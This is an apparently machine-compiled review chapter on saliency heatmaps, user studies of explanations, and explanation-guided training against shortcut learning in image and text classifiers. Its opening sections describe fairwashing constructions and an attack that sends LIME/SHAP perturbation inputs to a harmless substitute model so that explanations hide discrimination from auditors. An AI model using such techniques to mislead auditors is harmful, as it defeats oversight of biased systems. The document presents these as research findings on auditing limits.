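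Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, for any classifier, a builder who wants to hide something can construct another that behaves the same on the data, with the same training and test errors, but has almost any heatmaps the builder chooses. They also did this in practice for several explanation methods, architectures and datasets.

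The construction exploits the fact that real images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. Suppose that a network scores X-rays by the marker alone, f = m, and that a certain pixel over the lung has the value 0.5 in every real X-ray. Its builder could replace the network with

g = m + 100 × (l − 0.5),

where l is the value of that pixel. On real X-rays the second term is always 0, so f and g give identical scores. But the gradient of g is 100 for the lung pixel and 1 for the marker, so the heatmap shows a bright spot over the lung and almost nothing at the marker. Real images rarely have a pixel that never varies, but they do have many combinations of pixels that hardly vary, and these serve the same purpose. Anders and colleagues also propose modified explanation methods that are much harder to manipulate in this way.

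Methods that need only a model's outputs have a related weakness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on LIME and SHAP, which run the model on artificial variants of an input. The attacker adds a detector that recognises these variants and sends them to a harmless substitute model, while real cases still go to the discriminatory one. The explanations then describe the substitute. The survey also reports proofs that an auditor who relies on explanations without inspecting the model can still be deceived when the model's predictions are public. It concludes that this limits what explanations can guarantee but doesn't make them useless for auditing.

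These results assume a builder who sets out to deceive, which a developer debugging their own network can usually rule out. A milder version could still arise by accident, because training barely constrains how a network responds to changes that never occur in its data. An outside auditor can't rule out deception, and so can't accept a reassuring heatmap as evidence that a network is free of shortcuts. Realistic edits are harder to evade. Removing only the marker from a real X-ray lowers the scores of f and g by exactly the same amount. With a crude edit, such as a grey rectangle over the marker, the builder could train the network to detect the edit.

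## What people find when they use explanations

A faithful explanation helps only if the person looking at it notices the shortcut, interprets it correctly and acts on it. Studies of people using explanations have had mixed results, partly because some planted flaws are much easier to see than others.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known study comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

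They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME explanations for the same ten predictions and answered the same questions again.

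| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have led most of the students to the right diagnosis, but the flaw the researchers had built in was easy to see. Almost half of the students named the snow from the photographs alone, and both errors pointed to it. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from taking a second look. The students also never judged a sound classifier, which they might have found suspicious too.

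Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without training in machine learning, using classifiers that labelled online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. One classifier had learned from headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on websites about the two subjects. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Crowd workers who compared explanations from the two usually chose the cleaned version, even though it scored lower on the ordinary test. In another experiment, workers marked words that the first classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes and improved its accuracy on the websites, which the workers had never seen.

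In both experiments, people did better when software chose a varied set of examples to explain than when it chose them at random. A varied set matters most for rare cues.

### Predicting what a model will answer

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger wolf and husky test that included the missing comparison groups. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers for this and two other tasks, and about 240 per task passed their screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without any explanation. While studying, some participants also saw heatmaps, some saw only the answers, and others saw sham heatmaps, which marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the network. Half of the network's answers in the wolf and husky task were wrong,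 so recognising the animal did not help participants predict them.

The table gives the percentage of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly in the last round.

| Shown while studying | Wolf or husky | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Sham heatmap | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
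| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Input gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| Gradient × input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |

In the wolf and husky task, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly. Sham heatmaps did not help, so the benefit came from the information the real heatmaps gave about the network. Some methods also helped in the leaf task, but less. None helped in the fox task, which was to understand the errors of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

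Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which regions of an image the network uses, but not which features of those regions matter. Snow is obvious once a heatmap highlights it, but a heatmap over a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour matters. Across the three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits the explanation, but three tasks are too few to rule out the effect of other differences between the tasks.

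They also found that some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores helped people least. They measured faithfulness by deleting highlighted pixels, a test that can be misleading. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that this score predicts usefulness, but only weak evidence that less faithful explanations help people more.

### Deciding whether to recommend a model

Deciding whether a network is fit for use is different from predicting its answers. In the 2020 study that tested attribution methods on four kinds of fault, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a network's answers and heatmaps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons.

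| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ratings. Participants firmly rejected the network trained with wrong labels, mostly because its answers were wrong. They rejected networks with randomised weights, and networks tested on unfamiliar breeds, for the same reason. The heatmaps mattered more for the network that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the network. When Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps, this network's median rating was the same as the sound network's.

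People can easily see that a network has mistaken a beagle for a pug, so participants had little need for heatmaps to spot the other faults. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants might rely less on the network's answers in a task they know nothing about. Everyone saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how participants would have rated the networks without them.

Adebayo and colleagues added that comparison in a 2022 study. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. They warned a randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious cues and gave the others no warning.

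| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only concept activation vectors led people to reject the faulty model, and only when people had been given a warning. The researchers conclude that the methods are of doubtful use to practitioners, which is right if the goal is a clear rejection. But people who saw heatmaps gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, with or without a warning, while people who saw only predictions did not. Heatmaps may therefore be enough to prompt a closer look, even if they aren't enough to make people reject a model. Influential training examples seem only to have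 made people cautious about both models.

A study that collected ratings only for a faulty model would have missed this difference. Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, similarly gave some lay participants an accurate model and others an inaccurate one, and tested each model with and without explanations. Comparing the two models can separate justified distrust of the inaccurate one from general suspicion of both.

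### Practitioners looking for bugs

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine-learning practitioners investigate a network that recognised ten species of bird. In the scenario, an intern had built the network and left, and the practitioner had an hour to decide whether it was ready to deploy. They could use heatmaps, written summaries of the features the network used for each species, a search function, and a table showing which species it confused. For the summaries, crowd workers named what the heatmaps highlighted.

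The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other species had one. Some test photographs had no cactus, so this shortcut caused visible errors. The network also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, but its answers were right because the test photographs had water too.

Two-thirds of the practitioners found bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs with suitable corrections, and some experienced practitioners found up to seven. They often suggested specific repairs, such as treating male and female pine grosbeaks as separate classes because the males are red and the females yellow. The practitioners had some help, since the researchers brought up four failures after letting them explore freely. The study had no comparison group working without explanations.

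Most practitioners started from the network's errors and did not think to check whether it reached its correct answers for bad reasons unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such cases by accident while investigating an error. Starting from errors makes it hard to find a Clever Hans predictor, which gets correct answers by relying on a shortcut.

Practitioners also misread the explanations. Some assumed that whatever the network highlighted in a correctly classified photograph must be relevant, and so treated the features behind wrong answers as irrelevant. One decided from a few images that the network was biased towards colour for most species, then looked only for evidence that confirmed this. Practitioners could have tested such ideas with a search across the dataset, but only half used it.

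People with little experience of image models often didn't know where to begin, and asked for guidance on which explanations to use for which problem. According to Balayn and colleagues, hearing how other participants had used the tool was enough to help those who were stuck find bugs. Most experienced practitioners kept to the heatmaps they knew and were reluctant to try the written summaries.

### What engineers want from heatmaps

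Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, interviewed five engineers who used heatmaps in their work. All five valued heatmaps for judging whether a model would work on unfamiliar images, but several found the work exhausting. One usually had time to check only some of the wrong answers. Another, whose classifier had more than 4,000 classes, looked at only a few major ones. Engineers who check this way are unlikely to find a shortcut that produces correct answers.

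The engineers also worried that they couldn't tell whether a few strange heatmaps showed a pattern or just noise, and one compared using them as evidence to cherry-picking. Even when the problem was clear, they often didn't know how to fix it. One engineer had tried adding data to balance a failing class, but the results were disappointing.

They asked for a graphical tool that would sort and filter heatmaps, pick out the interesting cases and show how common each problem was. They also wanted a way to correct which parts of an image the model used, as long as it took little extra work and did not lower accuracy, which one engineer called "still the king". Sun and colleagues later built a tool that groups heatmaps by the objects they highlight and retrains the network on the user's corrections.

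Five volunteers who already use heatmaps can't show how common these problems are. A larger experiment, reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), found a related problem when developers prepare explanations for others. Of the developers' solutions, 98% explained individual predictions by marking parts of the image, often with no instructions for reading the marks.

*Feature salience* (2026) argues that many developers and users assume a highlighted feature must be informative about the label, whereas attributions often follow how conspicuous the feature is. The paper applies this criticism to the copyright tag on horse photographs, where the heatmap and the tag's link to the label were persuasive together. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also tested the tag by editing photographs, which gave them evidence that an engineer who looks only at the heatmap doesn't have.

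### Feedback from people who are not experts

Some systems ask users to correct an explanation, for example by marking words that a text classifier should ignore. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies of this approach and related research on how people respond to explanations.

A survey found that people can give more useful feedback than just correct labels, but that this feedback is incomplete and imprecise. People concentrate on the few features that surprise them most and ignore the rest. Lay people in particular are poor at adjusting numerical weights. Fixing individual predictions can also make the model worse overall. The survey therefore recommends combining feedback from several people and letting them review and change it before developers use it to update the model.

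More detailed explanations don't always help. The survey cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people all of a model's internal workings made them worse at noticing its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in. Explanations and feedback also have mixed effects on trust. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations of a poor model reduced trust, and that being able to give feedback restored some of it. Honeycutt and colleagues found that giving feedback lowered trust whether or not the model improved.

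The evidence for successful repairs comes mostly from easy cases. Five of the 15 studies used the same collection of online posts as Ribeiro and colleagues, in which even punctuation can reveal the class. Simply cleaning the text would remove many such cues, with no need for explanations. Four studies simulated the feedback instead of asking people, and only two used pretrained language models. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen the approach widely deployed by 2021.

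### When an explanation adds something new

The results are mixed partly because people sometimes already know the information in an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two controlled studies of people making decisions with help from a model. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive text, but barely helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, probably because people can do this well by reading it.

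The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to see what they lack. In the wolf and husky study, 12 of the 27 students named the snow before seeing any explanations, so the explanations could have revealed that cue to at most 15. A shortcut that nobody notices from the images and the model's answers alone would be a better test of whether explanations help.

When researchers plant the flaw themselves, a study's results are easier to interpret, but the task is less like ordinary debugging. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, simulated both the AI's recommendations and their explanations to control the size and direction of the bias. The researchers acknowledge that this limits what the study can show about real AI systems. Simulated explanations can describe the simulated bias exactly, but the explanations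 developers work with may be wrong.

### Automated reading of explanations

Software can take over some of the heatmap reading that engineers find exhausting. SpRAy clusters heatmaps, but a person still has to recognise the suspicious groups. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) goes further by combining each heatmap with a map that labels the regions of the image, then summarising in a table how much the model relies on each kind of region. For the wolf classifier, such a table could list snow near the top without anyone opening a heatmap. In tests on two datasets, the method detected shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of images. It is less suited to cues without a location, such as sharpness.

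*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) replaces visual judgement with a statistical test. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each of three models, and compares the rankings across a dataset. A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce such a result. A developer can use this to tell whether a few odd heatmaps form a pattern, but only with suitable models to compare.

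Language models could also judge whether an explanation highlights something relevant to the task. Karvonen and colleagues used one instead of a person to judge the internal features of a profession classifier. To show that a language model can find unknown shortcuts, researchers would have to give it explanations from both sound and faulty models, without naming the shortcut, and count both its successes and its false alarms.

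Researchers are also using language models to help people understand explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses conversation to correct people who read more into an explanation than it supports, which might have helped the practitioners who misread the bird heatmaps. But a language model can add errors, so a developer who reads only a written summary of a heatmap has to trust both the model that wrote the summary and the method that produced the heatmap. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants used written explanations to predict an AI agent's next move, and the researchers also asked them to identify any hallucinations in the text.

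## Training a model to give the right explanations

Explanation-guided learning aims to correct, during training, which parts of an input a network relies on. The developer supplies rationale masks, which mark the relevant part of each input, and the training procedure penalises the network when its attributions fall outside them. The method assumes that training a network to give different explanations will also change the evidence it bases its answers on, but experiments only partly support this assumption.

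### The loss in Right for the Right Reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added the penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Their loss has three terms:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ × ∂[Σₖ log ŷₙₖ]/∂xₙᵢ )² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

The first term rewards right answers. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. The second term is new. For each irrelevant feature, it adds the squared gradient of the log probabilities. Aₙᵢ is 1 if feature i is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise, the reverse of a rationale mask. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights θⱼ. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂, which control how much each penalty counts.

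Suppose two networks score X-rays for a disease, one by s = 3m + o and the other by s = 4o, where m and o are again the strengths of the printed marker and the lung opacity. Both convert the score into a probability of disease, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). On a sick patient's X-ray with m = o = 1, both get s = 4 and p = 0.982. The first term is therefore 0.018 for each, so training on the label alone would not favor either network.

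With two classes, the gradient in the second term is the marker's weight times (1 − 2p). This is 3 × (−0.964) = −2.89 for the first network, or 8.36 when squared, and 0 for the second. If λ₁ is 0.002, the penalty nearly doubles the first network's loss, from 0.018 to 0.035, and leaves the second's unchanged. The logarithm matters because the gradient of p itself would be only 0.05 for the first network, where p is already close to 1. Ross and colleagues found that penalising log probabilities worked best.

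Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. Choosing λ₁ is harder than choosing most settings, since the validation data usually contain the same shortcut, and a network trained without the penalty would score best on them. They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal, as in the example. Missing that value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ left the network no better than guessing.

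The main image test, Decoy MNIST, put a grey square in one corner of each handwritten digit. In training, the square's shade indicated the digit, while in the test set it was random. An ordinary network scored 55%, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Penalising gradients inside the squares brought accuracy back to about 96%.

### Contextual decomposition and the skin-lesion patches

The gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory that training needs. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoided this by penalising a different explanation. Contextual decomposition follows a chosen group of features S through the network and splits each layer's output into a part due to the group and a remainder. At the end, the score is

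g(x) = β(x) + γ(x),

where β is the group's contribution and γ is everything else. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), converts the contributions to a probability scale and adds

λ Σᵢ Σ_S | β(xᵢ, S) − target |

to the usual loss, where i runs over the examples and S over the groups that the developer has chosen. For a shortcut, the target is 0.

Because β scores a group, the developer can treat features acting together differently from features acting alone. Rieger and colleagues used this on digits whose colours matched their labels in training but were inverted in the test. A single pixel reveals a digit's colour but not its shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels and left those of groups free. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. A penalty on gradients left it at 0.2%, and a penalty on Expected Gradients raised it to 10%, the same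 as guessing. A developer can also do the reverse and set a target for a pair of features whose joint effect is unwanted.

For their medical case, Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. A program could mask the patches by dividing each photograph into segments and picking out those whose colour differed from skin, so the researchers did not have to draw the masks by hand.

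| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but it scored only one or two hundredths higher than leaving out the photographs with patches, a method that needs no explanations. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train with small batches and kept them from tuning it properly.

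The most dangerous error is missing a malignant lesion that has a patch beside it, but the test set had no images of such lesions. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) created some by pasting patches into 361 photographs of malignant lesions. An ordinary network misdiagnosed significantly more of these lesions as benign with the patches than without them. They did not run this test on a network trained with CDEP, so CDEP's effect on these errors is unknown.

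### Correcting explanations in rounds

Making masks for a whole dataset can take a lot of work, and much of it is wasted if the network already uses the right evidence for most examples. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which a person reviews only the examples the software selects. In each round, the software chooses an example and shows the person the network's prediction and an explanation of it. If both are right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, they supply the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the features that should not have counted. The software then retrains the network, and the rounds continue until the network is good enough or the budget runs out.

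The features a user marks can serve as a mask for the gradient penalty, or the software can use them to make counterexamples, which are copies of the example that keep its label but have the marked features randomised. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on pictures of clothing with decoy squares, using a program that simulated a user who never made mistakes. Accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per picture, and 85% with either three counterexamples per picture or the gradient penalty.

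They also studied a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added. The task was to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from fungus-infected ones, using images that recorded many wavelengths of light. A network scored 99%, which seemed too good because many infected leaves had no visible spots. Clustering its Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently in the two groups.

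A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the researchers used the outline of the leaf as the mask and penalised Grad-CAM attributions outside it. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%. To test the network without the shortcut, they replaced the background of every test image with an average colour.

| Replacement for the background | Original network | Retrained network |
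|---|---|---|
| Average of the background regions | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

This is good evidence of a real change because it comes from editing the cue, not from a heatmap. Schramowski and colleagues also tried to stop a network from relying on the copyright tag on horse photographs, but the evidence there is weaker. The heatmaps stopped highlighting the tag and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, which could mean that the network had given up a useful shortcut or that it had simply become worse. The method is designed for rounds of correction, but in the leaf study all the masks came from a single judgement by the biologist.

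### XMD, a tool for text

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source tool that lets people without programming experience correct text classifiers. It displays a sentence with its important words highlighted, and the user clicks on a word to remove or add importance. Another view ranks words by their average importance across the dataset, and one click there can apply to every sentence containing a word. For example, a user might remove importance from the word "muslims" throughout a hate-speech dataset. The tool then retrains the model with an extra loss term, the distance between each marked word's attribution and its target, which is 0 if the user removed importance and 1 if the user added it.

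Lee and colleagues report that this improves accuracy by up to 18% on shifted data, meaning text from different sources than the training set. Their largest gain in sentiment classification was on a second collection of film reviews, where accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.5%, a relative increase of 15%. The hate speech results were less encouraging. On posts from the social network Gab, the original classifier scored 64.5%, and the retrained versions scored between 59.3% and 67.9%, depending on the form of the loss and which predictions it covered.

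The feedback in these accuracy tests came from existing annotations of important words and from a list of terms for social groups, not from users. The accuracy results therefore show what fairly complete feedback can achieve, and earlier research on people's corrections suggests that real feedback would be less complete. Two graduate students tried the interface and needed about 60 seconds per example, compared with 110 for marking important words from scratch.

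### How a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

A penalty on explanations can fail even when training reduces it to zero. Suppose a network scores X-rays by the marker alone, using

f = min(1, max(0, 2m − 0.5)),

and that the marker is always either absent (m = 0) or fully printed (m = 1). The score is 0 without the marker and 1 with it, so the network relies on nothing else. But the score is flat around both values, and the gradient is 0 on every X-ray in the data. A penalty on this gradient would leave the network exactly as it was. The builder who disguised a network's heatmaps in the earlier fairwashing experiments did so deliberately. Here the training procedure could arrive at a similar result by itself, because flattening the score near the training examples is one way to lower the loss.

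Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient found nearby. Their term is

λ × max ‖ A ⊙ ∇f(x + A ⊙ ξ) ‖,

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature and the maximum is over all changes ξ up to a chosen size ε. Since A is 0 for relevant features, only the irrelevant ones change. In the example, any ε above 0.25 is enough to reach the slope, where the gradient is 2. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so they sample random changes, search by following gradients, or compute an upper bound. They report 20% fewer errors than the best previous methods.

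Another approach penalises changes in the prediction itself when irrelevant features vary. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) found that most methods of this kind matched or beat gradient penalties on every benchmark, with worst-group accuracy 3% to 10% higher on two real datasets.

There is also direct evidence that networks adapt to the particular explanation that training penalises. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer et al., 2022) compared six methods, including three that penalise attributions to the patches in the ISIC photographs, and then measured how strongly three kinds of heatmap highlighted the patches.

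| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% | 88.4% |
| CDEP | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% | 87.9% |

According to Grad-CAM, the network trained with a Grad-CAM penalty had almost stopped using the patches. LIME still highlighted them, though less than before. A developer should therefore check a repair with a different explanation method from the one used in training. Accuracy didn't improve with any of the six methods, but even a successful repair might not raise it if patches remain a reliable sign of a benign lesion in the test images.

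### Better heatmaps without better predictions

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested whether heatmaps and predictions improve together. In their first task, networks looked for enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. One source supplied 90% of the sick patients in training but only 10% in the test. The masks excluded the edges of the image, where differences between the sources were obvious. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays taken from the front and those taken from the back. Its masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

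They compared two gradient penalties with three other uses of the masks. The first trained networks on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The second used the full image but penalised differences between the network's internal activations for that image and for its shuffled copy. The third trained a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart, and trained the classifier to make them indistinguishable. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the mask and the highest-scoring pixels of an Integrated Gradients heatmap, divided by their combined area.

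| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Gradient penalty, difference between classes | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

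An AUC of 0.20 is far below chance because the shortcut indicated the wrong label in the test. For pneumonia, the method with the best predictions had the worst heatmaps. Predictions and heatmaps did improve together on synthetic images, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that some of the misleading cues lay inside the masks. Turning a patient around changes how both the lungs and the shoulders look, so a network can recognise the view from the area inside the mask alone. They also caution that they used small datasets and large shifts. Their results show that overlap with a mask is a poor guide to whether a repair has worked, but do not settle which kinds of shortcut such a repair can remove.

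### The 2026 test of explanation-guided learning

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background that went with each kind of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test set it matched only 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

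They trained two architectures, a ResNet-18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The mask E was the exact outline of the clothing. They added each of four objectives to the usual loss, with a weight λ:

| Objective | What it asks of the network | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Recognise the clothing when an average background replaces everything else | Classification error on the foreground-only image |
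| Uncertainty | Give every class the same probability when the clothing is covered | Divergence from equal probabilities |
| Invariance | Keep attribution inside the mask | ‖ ξ ⊙ (1 − E) ‖₁ |
| Alignment | Make the heatmap resemble the mask | 1 − cosine similarity of ξ and E |

Here ξ is the input-gradient heatmap, scaled so that its scores add up to 1. If 60% of the attribution falls on the clothing, the Invariance loss is 0.4. Invariance and Alignment act on the explanation, while Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the mask to make new training images.

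On average, the two objectives that act on explanations raised the share of attribution inside the mask by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The sufficiency objective improved the heatmaps less, but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The gains came mainly where the shortcut was strong, and there were almost none on data without a shortcut. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. Combining all four objectives worked well for some of the coloured squares, but often lowered accuracy on images where the shortcut still held.

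These figures may overstate how well the objectives would work in practice, because Dembinsky and colleagues report results for the λ that gave each objective its highest accuracy on the test set with random cues. Developers often have no such data. Even with this advantage, the attribution penalties achieved little.

They also tested each network on images that showed only the clothing or only the shortcut. After training with Sufficiency, the ResNet-18 generally did better on the clothing alone and worse on the shortcut alone, most clearly for the squares and for strongly correlated backgrounds. The other objectives had smaller and less consistent effects. The transformer showed the same pattern, though it started from a higher accuracy and had less room to improve.

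Heatmaps that agreed better with the mask were not always more faithful to the network. The researchers tested faithfulness by deleting pixels in the order each heatmap ranked them. In one case with the coloured square, the combined objective increased accuracy, reliance on the clothing and agreement with the mask, but reduced faithfulness for the explanation methods they tested. They suggest that training shifted the heatmaps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's actual reliance. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because earlier experiments showed that deletion tests can be misleading.

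### Why colour shortcuts resisted the repair

The tint harmed the ordinary networks about as clearly as the square did, but none of the objectives dealt with it reliably, because it covered the clothing too. If a red tint goes with shirts, a foreground-only picture of a shirt is still red, so Sufficiency keeps training the network on the shortcut. Invariance and Alignment can't exclude it either, because a network can detect the tint in the shirt's pixels and produce a heatmap entirely inside the mask. These two came closer to matching Sufficiency on colour, though their gains were still small. Sharpness and contrast in chest X-rays would probably cause the same difficulty.

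The study used artificial images and perfect masks, and shortcuts in natural images may be harder to separate from the object. It used only input gradients to guide training, so a penalty on another type of explanation might work better. The researchers also did not tune the four weights of the combined objective together, which may have made its results worse.

### When the repair is worth trying

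The developer has to know what to exclude, because a mask over a known cue affects only that cue. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches in the skin photographs, heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of the images, which may be another shortcut. Masking everything outside the relevant region, such as the leaf in the sugar beet images, can also exclude cues there that nobody has noticed. Ross and colleagues also tried working without masks, by repeatedly training a new network to avoid whatever the previous ones had relied on. One repetition fixed the problem on Decoy MNIST, but some later networks used the grey squares again, and an expert still had to decide which network was right for good reasons.

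The cue also has to be separable from the real signal, and the network needs enough of that signal to do without the cue. Schramowski and colleagues could not get a network given ordinary colour photographs of the leaves to ignore the agar completely. The network given more wavelengths could rely on light outside the visible range, where the leaves themselves differed. For cues with no location, counterfactual training data or penalties on concept directions may work better.

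Finally, the masks have to cover the cue, but there don't have to be many of them. Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to another with masks for only 50 images, 0.2% of the training set, by including some of them in every batch. Ghitu and colleagues needed masks for 20% of the examples. Masks drawn by software can miss part of the cue. Nauta and colleagues found that the masks for the skin patches sometimes missed the edges, so they enlarged them before use. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments on decoy digits, masks that covered only part of the square worked almost as well as complete ones for most of the methods.

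The same experiments also trained models with arbitrary masks, a control that developers can copy. CDEP raised accuracy on the decoy digits by 18.2 points with correct masks and by 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so most of its benefit there did not come from the information in the masks. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks and 3.3 with arbitrary ones. A developer who has good masks for a separable cue should probably start by training on foreground-only images and judge the result by accuracy on images where the cue is absent or misleading.

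## Removing a shortcut from the data or the model, and how repairs compare

A penalty on attributions requires knowing where in the image the cue is, so it works poorly for a tint that covers the whole image. Other repairs require knowing only which images contain the cue, and one requires only a person who can recognise the right answer. These repairs edit the network's internal activations, add training images, or give more weight to the groups on which the network fails. Only some of them use explanations, so comparing them can show whether the explanations are worth the effort.

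### Class Artifact Compensation

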